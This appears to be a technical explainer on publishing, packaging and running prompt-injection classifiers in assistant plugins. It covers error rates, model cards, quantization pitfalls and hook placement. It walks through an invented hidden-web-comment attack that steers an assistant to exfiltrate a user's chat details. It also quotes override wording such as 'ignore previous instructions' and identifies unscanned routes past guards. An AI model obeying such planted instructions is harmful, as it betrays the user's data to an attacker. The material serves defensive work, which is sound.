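# Distributing prompt-attack classifiers through assistant plugins and public model hubs, and monitoring them after release

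## What is a prompt classifier, and who publishes, packages and runs one?

A prompt classifier is a model, usually a small one, that estimates the probability that a piece of text is an attack on a language model. Companies, academic groups and individual developers publish these classifiers on model hubs, which are public sites like Hugging Face that host model files in versioned repositories. Other developers build the classifiers into plugins for AI assistants, and the plugins run on machines that neither the classifier's maker nor the plugin's author controls.

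*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Meta's open-source guard software for AI agents, describes a typical case. A user asks a travel assistant to plan five days at the beach for under $2,000, and the assistant fetches a popular review site. An attacker has planted a comment in the page's code, invisible in a browser, that instructs the model to drop its task, summarise the user's chat history and send the summary to an outside address. The guard software first passes the page's text to Meta's prompt classifier. If the classifier flags the page, the software drops it and the comment never reaches the model. Otherwise, the assistant may adopt the attacker's goal and put the user's names, dates and budget into a web request.

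The travel example is invented, but such pages exist. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, plus two search engines for internet-facing servers, and confirmed 15,387 instructions to AI systems on 11,722 pages. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the cases, though a keyword search finds stock wording more easily than new wording. Few of the instructions resemble the theft in the travel example. In the main web crawl, site operators had put four-fifths of them on their own sites, and common aims were to protect content or expose bots. When Khodayari and colleagues tested such instructions on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%.

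### Prompt injection and jailbreak

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. It works because many applications give the model trusted instructions and outside material as one stretch of text, with no reliable boundary between them. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the assistant. In an indirect one, the attacker places it in material the assistant reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, and an innocent user triggers it. The documentation of OpenClaw, an assistant that people run for themselves, warns that even if only the owner can send messages, any page, attachment or pasted log may carry an attacker's instructions.

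A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety training. In *NEW to LLM Guard*, the security company Protect AI adopts the developer Simon Willison's distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections: a prompt injection attacks an application built on a model, while a jailbreak attacks the safety filters inside the model. The two often use similar wording, and an order to ignore all previous instructions can serve either purpose.

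Publishers define prompt attacks differently, and the meaning of a classifier's score depends on the definition. Protect AI removed most jailbreaks from the training data of its second model, *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, and warns on the model card that it does not detect them. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024) had separate labels for injections and jailbreaks. Meta's example of an injection was a polite request, placed on a website, to recommend one product over all others. Meta dropped the injection label in the next version, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, because it had found the objective "too broad to be useful", and it now counts a text as malicious only if the text explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions. Under that definition the product request is harmless, although an assistant that obeyed it would be serving the website against its user's interests.

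### Scores, thresholds and errors

The score normally runs from 0 to 1. In the developer guide Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the text "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and an order to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. Real inputs also land in between, so somebody has to choose a threshold: the score at or above which the plugin treats an input as an attack. Write s(x) for the score of a text x and t for the threshold. Two error rates follow:

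- False-positive rate = P( s(x) ≥ t, given that x is harmless ), the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags.
- False-negative rate = P( s(x) < t, given that x is an attack ), the share of attacks that the classifier misses.

Raising t never increases the false-positive rate and never reduces the false-negative rate. Many papers report recall (the true-positive rate), which is 1 minus the false-negative rate.

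AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes a classifier's performance without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn attack scores above a randomly drawn harmless input, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1. A classifier can have a high AUC and still be close to useless at the thresholds people need. On Meta's private test of English jailbreaks, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 has 0.998. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the first version missed 78.8% of the attacks and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 2.5%. In the older model, the highest-scoring 1% of harmless prompts scored above nearly four-fifths of the attacks, which barely lowered the AUC because so few harmless prompts were involved.

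### Two designs

Most published prompt classifiers consist of an encoder and a classification layer. An encoder is a language model that turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and doesn't generate text. Microsoft's DeBERTa is the usual choice, and Protect AI, Meta and the German company deepset all built on it. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one pass, the encoder then computes a vector for each token that takes the surrounding tokens into account. The classification layer, which the publisher adds and trains on labelled examples, turns the encoder's output into one number per label. If there are two labels, and the harmless label's number is h and the attack label's is a, the attack score is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eʰ).

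The input is a single string. In *Deepset*, its documentation page on deepset's classifier, Mozilla.ai tells developers to pass in the raw prompt or the retrieved snippet and nothing else; the output is a label and a probability for each class. The string also has to fit the model's window, the stretch of text that it takes in at once. For both sizes of Prompt Guard 2 the window is 512 tokens, a few hundred English words, so software that scans a long web page has to cut it into segments. In exchange the model is cheap. On a data-centre graphics card, Meta measured 92.4 milliseconds per 512-token text for the larger model and 19.3 for the smaller. (The names, 86M and 22M, undersell the size. As Meta explained for the first version, "86M" counts only the backbone and leaves out 192 million parameters of word embeddings.)

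An encoder of this kind has no information about what the user asked for or where the text came from. The same sentence, "Forward this to the accounts department", is ordinary in a colleague's email and suspicious in a product review. Meta acknowledged in 2024 that inputs can be benign or malicious depending on their use within an application. A few newer encoders accept a little context, such as Sheltron, a 2026 release that takes extra tokens specifying the role and source of the text.

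The alternative is a generative model that gives a verdict. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares fifteen published classifiers on the text that agents' tools return. It also tests two judges of this kind, built by prompting general-purpose models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Liu gave each judge the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first word of the answer. A judge can therefore use context that an encoder lacks, but it requires running a far larger model on every tool output, and in Liu's tests the judges still caught fewer injections than the best small classifiers.

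Publishers can also train a generative model to classify prompts. Prismor, one of Liu's fifteen, is an example with 1.5 billion parameters. SingGuard-NSFA, from July 2026, combines both designs in one model. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* describes two modes. One writes an analysis and then a structured judgment for human reviewers. The other, which is faster, feeds the model's internal representation of the text into small classification layers and returns a result in 45 to 57 milliseconds. Because the model that writes the analysis follows instructions, the attacker's text could steer it. To prevent this, SingGuard's developers wrapped outside text in boundary tags during training.

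### Publisher, plugin maintainer, operator

The publisher trains the classifier and uploads it. The plugin maintainer writes the code that connects the classifier to an assistant. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the assistant with the plugin installed.

| Party | Decides | Can see |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Training data, labels, window, contents of the model card (the page describing the model's purpose, training, test results and limits) | Own test results, download counts, comments on the hub |
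| Plugin maintainer | Which text goes to the classifier, default threshold, what follows a flag or an error | The plugin's code, the model card, bug reports |
| Operator | Whether to install the plugin, local settings, trusted sources | The live text, the scores, the tasks that fail |

One person may hold two of these roles. The developer who uploads to Hugging Face as dannyliv publishes two classifiers and also maintains *Agent Guard Plugins*, the package that runs them. More often, different people or organizations hold the roles. Gen Agent Trust Hub's audit of *detecting-ai-model-prompt-injection-attacks* (2026) covers an independent developer's assistant add-on that downloads Protect AI's second model from Hugging Face. StackOne's *Defender* includes a 22-megabyte classifier in the package, so its operators don't need to download one from a hub.

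The maintainer's choices can matter as much as the model. By default, *Agent Guard Plugins* flags a text at a score of 0.4, and its web screening blocks at 0.85. It automatically screens the pages that the assistant fetches on the coding assistants Claude Code and Codex, and on an assistant named Hermes. On OpenClaw, it screens only what the assistant sends to its tools. If an OpenClaw operator's assistant opened the poisoned travel page, the plugin would not automatically scan the page's text, even though the same classifier was installed.

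The publisher doesn't see the traffic its classifier handles. *Agent Guard Plugins* runs the classifier inside the operator's own process, makes no network call to score a text, and writes its log to a file on the operator's machine. The publisher does see the hub's counters. The September 2026 record for Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* lists 4,494,080 downloads over an unstated period, although Meta had replaced the model more than a year before. A download count doesn't show how many assistants run the model, at what threshold, or on what kind of text. Protect AI learned of its first model's shortcomings largely from users' messages on Slack. Plugins with a cloud component are a partial exception. Gen's *Sage*, a security plugin for OpenClaw, checks web addresses against an online reputation service, but that is not the same as sending the publisher the text of every page.

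The operator sees the traffic but seldom knows how the classifier was built. Of the fifteen classifiers that Liu examined, only two come with enough published material for an outsider to audit the training data. Protect AI's second model is typical of the rest. Its model card gives the number of source datasets under each licence, 22 in total, but names only seven of them.

An example shows how the two gaps combine. PIGuard is a classifier that the academic researchers Li, Liu and colleagues presented in a 2025 paper, *PIGuard*. In Liu's replay of a simulated banking task, a tool returned a message confirming that the password had been updated, and PIGuard flagged it with a score of 1.00. An operator who drops flagged outputs would see a bill go unpaid even though there was no attack. The researchers could retrain the model, but they would not learn of the error unless the operator told them.

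### Releases from 2023 to 2026

The early releases are now mainly of historical interest, though newer ones still build on them. deepset uploaded *deberta-v3-base-injection* on 17 May 2023, according to the model's commit log. The company's *How to Prevent Prompt Injections* describes it as one of the first detectors of its kind on Hugging Face. deepset assembled 662 prompts, 263 of them injections, and reported 99.1% accuracy on the held-out part. It also called the model an additional layer of security, not a complete solution. Later evidence supports that caution more than the accuracy figure. Liu left the model out of the 2026 comparison because it flagged every harmless excerpt from software documentation.

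Protect AI's first model followed at the end of November 2023 and, by the company's count, passed 4.1 million downloads before its successor came out. The successor, *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, was on the hub by 22 April 2024, the date of a commit in its history. Protect AI had rebuilt the training set, and accuracy on 20,000 prompts from outside that set rose from 94.8% to 95.25%. Protect AI said that only commercial partners would get access to the stronger models it planned next.

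Meta released the first Prompt Guard in July 2024 with three labels (benign, injection and jailbreak). Prompt Guard 2, which has two sizes and two labels, replaced it in April 2025, and Meta tells developers to migrate. In August 2026, Meta still presented Prompt Guard 2 as the current version on its *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page.

Four of the fifteen classifiers in Liu's comparison appeared in 2026. The cards of two of them, Sheltron and Horizon-Labs, state that they were trained on agent inputs or tool outputs, which were rare in the older models' training data. The assistant plugins described above belong to the same wave, as do some releases that took much less work. HikmaAI (2026) converted Protect AI's second model to a faster file format without retraining it, and refers readers to the original card for all training details. An undated upload, astoreyai's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection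 Detector v1*, is the same Protect AI model trained further on 546 of deepset's prompts from 2023, which took 56 seconds on an ordinary processor. One of the two classifiers in *Agent Guard Plugins* also starts from Protect AI's weights. Anyone who installs any of these three relies in part on Protect AI's 2024 training set, which includes fifteen datasets that Protect AI's card does not name.

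## What must a model repository contain?

A prompt classifier's weights are only one step between a web page and a decision. For a text x and a threshold t, the whole route is:

flag x if calibrate( weights( cut( tokenize(x) ) ) ) ≥ t

Here "cut" means fitting the text to the model's input window, and "calibrate" means turning the model's outputs into a probability. The publisher chose how to do each step before measuring accuracy. If the repository leaves one out, the plugin maintainer's software library uses a default, often without an error message, and the published accuracy no longer applies to the classifier that the operator runs.

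Meta's repository for the first Prompt Guard has eleven files. One holds the weights, three belong to the tokenizer, and a configuration file describes the model's structure. The rest are the model card, the licence, a use policy, a checksum, a picture and a settings file for the hub. There is no separate threshold file. Hugging Face adds a few lines of sample code to such pages, showing how to load the model through its Transformers library. The code is nearly identical for every text classifier on the hub, so it can't include steps specific to one model.

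### Tokenizer and input format

The tokenizer gives each token a number, and the encoder looks up a learned vector for that number. If the vocabulary is wrong, the encoder looks up the wrong vectors and the scores are obviously nonsense. A tokenizer with the right vocabulary but slightly different rules is harder to catch, because it still splits ordinary sentences the same way. Meta modified Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer to resist attacks that fragment words or insert spaces. The underlying encoders are Microsoft's, so a developer who repackages the model might include Microsoft's standard tokenizer by mistake. Scores on a quick test would probably look normal, but the model would lose the added protection.

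Some mistakes appear only when a developer runs the model in a language other than Python. The card for *PIGuard onnx*, a repackaged copy of the PIGuard classifier, has a warning for these developers. If their code and the tokenizer both add the start token, the input begins with two start tokens.

Sheltron expects tokens for role, source and level of trust. If the text contains any of these tokens, the sample code replaces them with the "unknown" token, so a web page can't use them to be labeled as a trusted source. However, the code that the hub generates automatically on the same page passes in the text without these tokens. Bordair, another detector, expects a tag showing whether the text came from a keyboard, an image, a recording or a document. Its instructions are to install the Bordair package, which adds the tag, and not to call the model file directly.

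### Text longer than the window

marklkelly, in *bert-tiny-injection-detector*, describes a model with a window of 128 tokens, two of which mark the start and end. When a text is too long, the production service keeps the first 63 and the last 63 tokens, as in training. Standard truncation in Transformers keeps the first 126. Suppose that a 1,000-token web page has an attack in its last paragraph. The production service would read the attack, and the standard pipeline would not. If the attack were in the middle of the page, both would miss it.

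marklkelly reports nearly the same accuracy on texts above 128 tokens as on shorter ones. That result depends on the head-and-tail rule. It also comes from data without any really long pages, since marklkelly had dropped every example over 4,000 characters.

Other publishers leave the maintainer to handle long text. NeuralTrust's *Prompt Guard OSS Small*, a classifier for nine languages, reads the first 512 tokens, and the sample code discards the rest. NeuralTrust lists the remaining text as out of scope unless the maintainer adds windowing, which means scanning the text in several pieces. Meta recommends splitting long inputs into segments for Prompt Guard 2 but doesn't specify an overlap, without which an attack can be split between two segments.

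Sheltron specifies windows of 1,024 tokens, a stride of 768, and the highest score across all windows as the result. If windows start 768 tokens apart, adjacent windows overlap by about 250 tokens, and any attack shorter than that appears whole in at least one window. But in Hugging Face's tokenizer library, "stride" means the size of the overlap, so a developer who enters 768 there gets windows that start only about 250 tokens apart. A 3,000-token page then takes nine windows instead of four. This error only makes classification slower, but a publisher could prevent it by also stating the overlap.

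Taking the highest score across windows also raises the false-positive rate on long texts. If each harmless window had a 1% chance of reaching the threshold, and the windows were independent, a page of ten would have a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of being flagged. Windows from one page resemble each other, so the real figure is usually lower, but probably still above 1%. A threshold fitted on short prompts is therefore too low to give long pages the same false-positive rate.

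### Label map

The configuration file maps each output position to a label. If the map is wrong, a plugin will act on the wrong labels even though the scores are unchanged.

Socket's *openclaw-defender* page reproduces the documentation of a chat-bot plugin, last updated on 17 February 2026. The documentation lists the first version's three labels for both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, and its sample configuration applies a threshold of 0.8 to "non-benign labels". Meta's card for the second version lists only two labels, "benign" and "malicious", a change Meta had made ten months earlier. The mismatch may be only a documentation error, because the plugin runs its own model server, which could translate the labels.

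Meta's two label names are uncertain. The sample code on Meta's model card prints MALICIOUS, but according to Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard 2*, the repositories publish only the generic names LABEL_0 and LABEL_1, with 1 as the malicious class. If Mozilla.ai is right, a plugin that flags every label except "benign" will flag LABEL_0, the harmless class, and block nearly everything. A plugin that searches the label names for "injection" or "jailbreak" will find no match and block nothing.

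Code that identifies labels by position number can also fail. Tessl's *prompt guard*, an add-on skill for AI assistants, computes its score by adding the probabilities at positions 1 and 2. This works with the first Prompt Guard, which has positions 0 to 2, but Prompt Guard 2 has no position 2, so the same code stops with an error. The plugin's error handling then determines whether the text gets through. Meta's description of Prompt Guard 2 as a drop-in replacement for the first version holds only for code that doesn't depend on the old labels. Scoring one obvious attack and one greeting at start-up would expose all of these mistakes.

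A published model's label map can also contradict the model itself. Bordair's configuration file still names four classes, although every training example had one of two labels and the released model has two outputs. Bordair explains this on the model card and tells readers to ignore the four names, but a tool that relies on the configuration file could still report a type of attack that the model never learned to distinguish.

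### Calibration and threshold

Calibration adjusts the scores to match observed frequencies, so about 90% of the texts that score 0.9 should be attacks. Sheltron divides the attack output z by a constant T, called the temperature, and computes the probability as 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)). The repository has a separate calibration for each file format.

For example, if T = 2, a text with an uncalibrated score of 0.9 (z = 2.2) has a calibrated score of 0.75. At a threshold of 0.8, a plugin that skipped the division would wrongly flag this text. At a threshold of 0.5, skipping the division never changes whether a text is flagged, because dividing z by a positive number can't change its sign. Sheltron's default is 0.5, so a maintainer who forgot the temperature might not notice until an operator changed the threshold.

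NeuralTrust stores its threshold in a separate file, as the attack output minus the harmless output. The value is −1.34375, which corresponds to an attack probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.34375), or about 0.207. The hub's automatic code returns the label with the larger output, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. It therefore passes every prompt that scores between 0.207 and 0.5, and NeuralTrust warns that 0.5 won't reproduce the benchmark results. For marklkelly's model, the same default is too low. marklkelly blocks text at 0.9403, which gave 1% false positives on the validation data, and sends text to human review from 0.8692, which gave 2%. A threshold of 0.5 would flag more harmless text than either of these.

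When a publisher doesn't specify a threshold, the people who repackage the model choose their own. Sovraine's *prompt injection onnx* and HikmaAI both distribute Protect AI's second model. HikmaAI recommends a threshold of 0.85, while Sovraine's code chooses the label with the larger output. A text that scores 0.7 is therefore labelled an attack by Sovraine's package but harmless at HikmaAI's threshold. Neither choice is necessarily wrong, since a suitable threshold depends on the operator's traffic.

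### Conversion to ONNX and 8-bit integers

Publishers usually train classifiers in PyTorch, a large Python library. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a file format that stores a model's weights and the operations that use them, so a smaller program can run the model without PyTorch. Laiyer's *ONNX-converted models* include a version of deepset's 2023 classifier meant to run faster on ordinary processors. marklkelly needed ONNX because marklkelly's model runs in a Rust program on Fastly's network servers, within 128 MB of memory.

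Many developers also quantize the model, which means storing its weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit decimal numbers. ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models* gives the rule:

value = scale × (integer − zero point)

If a group of weights runs from −0.600 to 0.675, the 255 steps between the smallest and largest integers are each 0.005 wide, and the zero point is 120. A weight of 0.1234 becomes the integer 145, which represents 0.125. Rounding changes each weight by at most 0.0025, but the encoder combines millions of weights, and the errors might not cancel.

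Storing each parameter in one byte instead of four should shrink a file by about three-quarters, and marklkelly's went from 16.8 MB to 4.3 MB. Sheltron's shrank less, from 261 to 118 MiB, because parts of it stay at full precision. HikmaAI reports that its file shrank from 467 MB to 233 MB and that the estimated time per text fell from 15 to 30 milliseconds to 8 to 20. The 467 MB figure is puzzling because Socket's page lists 183 million parameters for Protect AI's model, which would take about 730 MB at four bytes each. HikmaAI doesn't explain the difference or report how the two files' scores compare.

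Such a comparison matters because a quantized classifier can behave differently on different processors. In *edge-guard*, orel12 took the threshold that gave 1% false positives at full precision and applied it to a quantized copy of the same classifier. The copy flagged 1.1% of harmless prompts on an ARM processor. On an older Intel-type processor, the same file flagged 100% of them, and scores moved by 0.43 on average.

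The cause was arithmetic overflow. The older chip lacks VNNI, a set of instructions for 8-bit multiplication, so it adds pairs of products in a 16-bit space that holds at most 32,767. Two products of 255 × 127 add up to 64,770, which the chip cuts off at that limit. To prevent this, orel12 used a setting that keeps the weights no larger than 64, so the largest possible sum is 32,640. HikmaAI quantized its copy with a configuration for chips that have VNNI, so anyone with an older chip should test the file before relying on it.

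StackOne now benchmarks a converted model only after checking that the conversion preserved its outputs. DanKau published such a check in *G2-Guard (ONNX)* for a 300-million-parameter safety classifier that also detects jailbreaks. All 94 test texts kept their label, and no score moved by more than 0.05. DanKau also names the exact revision that was converted. This is better evidence than most repositories offer, but a shift of 0.05 could still move a text's score from 0.87 to 0.82, below a threshold of 0.85. Whether that matters depends on how many texts score close to the threshold.

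Overall accuracy is a poor test of whether two model files agree, because they can disagree on many individual texts if the differences cancel out. On Sheltron's public test mixture, the full-precision model catches 94.19% of attacks and the 8-bit version 94.24%, but these figures don't show how often their verdicts differ. On Sheltron's internal test, the 8-bit version has a recall of 99.55% against 99.09%, so it must have given a different verdict on at least 0.46% of the attacks. The change is an improvement on that test, but it means the files are not interchangeable.

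A more useful test goes text by text:

1. Run both files on the same texts, on every type of processor that the publisher claims to support, and include texts that fill the whole window. (Sheltron had to keep one step of its 16-bit version at 32 bits to get valid numbers at full length.)
2. Record the largest and the average difference in score.
3. Collect several hundred texts that the original scores within 0.05 or 0.1 of the threshold, and count how many change sides. Most texts score near 0 or 1, so a random sample contains few of these.
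4. Measure both error rates again at the published threshold. If they have moved, fit a new threshold for the converted file.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 test texts score near the threshold, and the converted file classifies 50 of them differently from the original. Accuracy can change by at most half a percentage point, and it may not change at all.

Some conversions don't suit a classifier. *Prompt-Guard (GGUF)*, by mondk, offers a classifier in a format mainly used for text-generating models, and the hub automatically adds instructions to its page for users to "chat with the model".

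### Licences, access gates and copies

NeuralTrust's MIT licence and HikmaAI's Apache 2.0 licence both allow commercial use. Sheltron releases its model for noncommercial research only, so a company can't simply put it in a product. A plugin's licence may not cover the classifier it uses. The openclaw-defender code is under the MIT licence, but its default classifier, Prompt Guard 2, is under Meta's Llama 4 licence.

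Prompt Guard 2's licence lets people redistribute the model if they include the agreement and an attribution notice and prominently display "Built with Llama". Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need separate permission from Meta. Anyone who uses Prompt Guard 2 or its outputs to train another model and distributes the result must give it a name that begins with "Llama". The Vietnamese version, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M-vi*, has both the required name and the notice. marklkelly trained the small detector partly on the scores of a Protect AI model. If those scores had come from Prompt Guard 2, the detector's name would have had to begin with "Llama".

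Meta also gates access to the files. Operators must give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation, and accept the licence. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation, they must then log in from the machine that downloads the model. A plugin therefore can't download Prompt Guard 2 unattended on a new computer. The plugin's maintainer can choose an ungated classifier, point the plugin at someone else's copy, or ask every operator to apply for access.

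hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* accompanies one such copy, a re-upload of the smaller model with no access form. hipocap gives no reason for the re-upload, though it clearly lets users avoid the form. The card repeats Meta's text but omits the licence agreement and the "Built with Llama" line. It also repeats Meta's sample code, which loads the larger model from Meta's gated repository, so a user who runs it gets a different model or an access error. The hub counted 282 downloads of the copy in a month, against 7,722 for the original, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*. Meta's corrections to its own repository don't reach the copy unless hipocap uploads them, and nothing on the card proves that the weights are the same.

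### What a model card should state

- What counts as an attack, and which output position stands for it.
- Which texts the classifier is for. NeuralTrust rules out instructions hidden in web pages, emails and tool output, so its model is the wrong choice for the poisoned travel page, however well it does on typed prompts. The tested languages belong here too.
- The exact route from text to score: the tokenizer, any tags or special tokens, the window, the overlap, and the rule for long inputs. Code that reproduces the route is better than a description.
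- The calibration and the threshold, with the data behind them and the false-positive rate they aim for. Software should be able to read both from a file.
- Test results at that threshold, on sources that the training data did not include. orel12's classifier caught 99.5% of attacks at 1% false positives when training and test texts came from the same collections. When orel12 held out whole collections and retrained, the average fell to 61.7%, and to 16.0% on the hardest one.
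- Results on harmless text, reported separately. NeuralTrust aimed for 1% false positives and publishes rates of up to 83.4% on outside datasets, which is unflattering and very useful to a maintainer.
- The revision of each test dataset and of the model itself. NeuralTrust gives both a revision for each dataset and a test date, 26 August 2026, but identifies the model only as the main version, which can change.
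- How often a flag is correct when attacks are rare. marklkelly estimates that if 2% of inputs are attacks, about one block in three will be a mistake.
- For every converted file, the source revision, the conversion settings, the processors tested and the results of the agreement test.
- The base model, any teacher model and the training datasets, with their licences. NeuralTrust describes its training data only as private, which leaves an outsider unable to check whether a test set overlaps with it.
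- Known failures, and an address for reporting new ones. marklkelly warns that harmless documentation may trigger the detector if it quotes an attack. orel12 goes further and tells readers not to deploy the model as it stands, because it flagged 35.1% of 433 harmless prompts that contained words such as "ignore" and "pretend".

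## How does a plugin run the classifier?

A plugin runs the classifier from hooks, which are points in the assistant's run where a plugin can inspect, change or stop the data passing through. The assistant's developers decide where the hooks are and what a plugin may do at each one. Even a perfect classifier can't stop an attack if the attack doesn't pass through a hook the plugin uses, or if the assistant ignores the plugin's output there.

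### One request, four hooks

Take the travel example again, with its hidden comment on the review site. A plugin can look at the request at four points.

| Point in the run | What the plugin can see | OpenClaw | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message | The beach request, or a jailbreak or direct injection if the user typed or pasted one | `before_agent_run` can block; `message_received` only observes | `UserPromptSubmit` can block |
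| Tool call, before it runs | The review site's address; later, the request that carries the user's data away | `before_tool_call` can block, rewrite or ask the user | `PreToolUse` can block |
| Tool result, before the model reads it | The hidden comment | Tool-result middleware can replace the text; `after_tool_call` only observes | `PostToolUse` can replace the text but can't undo the call |
| Final answer | Data or links that the attack put into the answer | `message_sending` can rewrite or cancel; `message_sent` only observes | `Stop` runs after the model has finished its answer |

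The hidden comment first appears in the tool result. Before the fetch, the classifier can check only a web address. If the model follows the comment, a second tool call sends the user's names, dates and budget to the attacker. Because that call carries data rather than instructions, a prompt classifier may well score it as harmless.

A more useful check at that point is whether the tool call fits the user's request. In openclaw-defender, the chat-bot plugin on Socket's page, a language model makes this check by comparing the user's message with the tool and its arguments. In the documentation's example, the user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the check rejects a shell command that would delete files. A plugin can also check the final answer for leaked secrets. *Citadel Guard for OpenClaw*, from Mighty AI, scans for access keys and other credentials.

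Scanning tool results on OpenClaw takes some care. According to OpenClaw's *Hook reference*, a plugin receives the result at `after_tool_call`, but OpenClaw ignores whatever the plugin returns. At `tool_result_persist`, a plugin can rewrite the result before OpenClaw saves it in the conversation record. But that hook is synchronous, so according to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*, OpenClaw doesn't wait there for a reply from a classifier on a server.

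A plugin can suitably run the classifier in the tool-result middleware, which appears in OpenClaw's *Agent harness attempt runtime*. OpenClaw waits for the middleware to finish before it gives the result to the model, so the plugin has time to call a classifier and replace a flagged page. The plugin must declare the middleware in its manifest, and the operator must explicitly enable the plugin.

Citadel Guard's first version doesn't list the middleware among its hooks. According to its documentation, it protects against instructions in web pages through `after_tool_call`, but plugins can't block anything at that hook now and may never have been able to. Its `tool_result_persist` handler could act only on a verdict it already had, such as a cached one. A later version may have fixed this. Operators who follow the installation guide might not notice the problem, because the guide's test uses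 an attack typed as a chat message, which doesn't check whether the plugin scans web pages.

In early 2026, requests to OpenClaw's HTTP interface bypassed every plugin hook, according to *Citadel Guard for OpenClaw*. Citadel's developers had proposed a fix to OpenClaw and offered a proxy that scans these requests as they come in.

OpenClaw gives every `before_tool_call` handler a copy of the original arguments and uses the last rewrite it receives, so a classifier can approve the original arguments while another plugin replaces them. Once a plugin asks the user for approval, OpenClaw freezes the arguments.

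Claude Code usually runs a hook as a separate program. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes the steps for a tool call:

1. Claude Code compares the tool's name with the hook's matcher, a filter that the plugin maintainer or operator writes.
2. If the name matches, Claude Code starts the program and sends it the tool's name and input.
3. The program can return "deny" with a reason. Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason.
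4. If the program returns nothing, Claude Code continues with its normal permission checks.

The matcher determines what the classifier covers. If it names only the web-fetching tool, the classifier won't check a page that the assistant downloads with a shell command.

OpenAI's Codex, another coding assistant, also has hooks named PreToolUse and PostToolUse. *Agent Guard Plugins* uses PreToolUse to deny risky tool inputs and PostToolUse to block or clean flagged results. When Codex runs inside OpenClaw, plugins can block or observe Codex's own tools, but OpenClaw rejects attempts to rewrite those tools' arguments.

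### Where the model runs

The plugin can load the classifier into its own process, call a server on the same machine, or send the text to a remote service. The latency figures below are the developers' own claims.

| | Plugin's process | Local server | Remote service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | *Agent Guard Plugins* | openclaw-defender | Citadel Pro |
| Memory on the operator's machine | About 700 MB | One copy of the model for all assistants; size not stated | None for the model |
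| Claimed time per text | 18 ms with ONNX, 50 to 150 ms with PyTorch | 20 ms for the larger Prompt Guard 2, 10 ms for the smaller | Under 50 ms |
| Where the text goes | Stays in the process | Stays on the machine, unless a later check uses a remote model | To the vendor |
| Timeout and failure | Lets the text through | 3-second timeout; no stated rule for what follows | 2-second timeout, then blocks |

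Some of these claims are doubtful. openclaw-defender's figure for the larger Prompt Guard 2 comes without hardware or text length, and is less than a quarter of the 92.4 milliseconds that Meta measured on a full window. Short test texts could explain the difference. Citadel claims "sub-50ms" both for its hosted service and for a scanner that operators run on their own hardware, regardless of the hardware. The sample output of its statistics tool shows an average of 45 milliseconds and a 95th percentile of 120. If those values are realistic, one scan in twenty takes at least 120 milliseconds.

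None of the figures includes the time to load the model. *Agent Guard Plugins* downloads the classifier on first use, which takes about 30 seconds. The plugin allows a tool call if the scan times out, so the first calls after installation may go unscanned. Operators can avoid this by downloading the model in advance. In Claude Code, a hook that runs as a command starts a new process each time, so a simple script would have to reload the model for every call. Claude Code can instead send the hook's input over HTTP to a local server that keeps the model in memory.

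A classifier in the assistant's own process can also block the assistant's other work. OpenClaw is a JavaScript program, and its timeouts can't interrupt a synchronous JavaScript computation. A server avoids this problem and lets several assistants share one copy of the model. With *Agent Guard Plugins*, three assistants in separate processes would need about 2.1 GB for three copies.

Text sent to a local classifier may still leave the machine. By default, when openclaw-defender's classifier is unsure, the plugin sends the text to a large language model hosted by Cerebras. Operators with confidential data would need to turn this off or choose a model on their own machine. The classifier server also accepts connections on every network interface by default, so other computers may be able to reach it unless a firewall blocks them.

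The one real advantage of Citadel's remote service is that it also scans images, PDFs and office documents, which a text classifier can't read directly. The self-hosted version handles only text and downloads a model of about 685 MB.

### The cost of long inputs

The claimed times are for one text, but a web page may need many windows. Let L be the length of the page in tokens, W the window, and S the stride, here meaning the distance between the starts of neighbouring windows. For a page longer than one window, the number of windows is:

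n = 1 + ⌈(L − W) / S⌉

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For a page of 4,000 tokens, a window of 512 and a stride of 384, n = 1 + ⌈3,488 / 384⌉ = 11. If the classifier runs the windows one after another at 20 milliseconds each, the page takes 220 milliseconds. A task with 30 tool results of this length spends 6.6 seconds on scanning.

| Setup | One page | 30 pages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms per window, in sequence | 220 ms | 6.6 s |
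| 10 ms per window, in sequence | 110 ms | 3.3 s |
| Larger Prompt Guard 2 at Meta's 92.4 ms | 1.0 s | 30.5 s |
| Smaller Prompt Guard 2 at Meta's 19.3 ms | 212 ms | 6.4 s |
| All 11 windows in one batch, assuming 60 ms | 60 ms | 1.8 s |

The classifier can process several windows in one pass, called a batch. openclaw-defender's server accepts a list of texts, so a plugin can send all eleven windows together. On a graphics card with spare capacity, the batch may take little longer than a single window. The gain is usually smaller on an ordinary processor, because batching doesn't reduce the total arithmetic and one window may already use the processor's full capacity.

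A plugin can also stop scanning at the first window that reaches the threshold. This saves time only on pages it flags, because harmless pages, which are most of the traffic, still need all eleven windows. Each window is also another chance of a false alarm.

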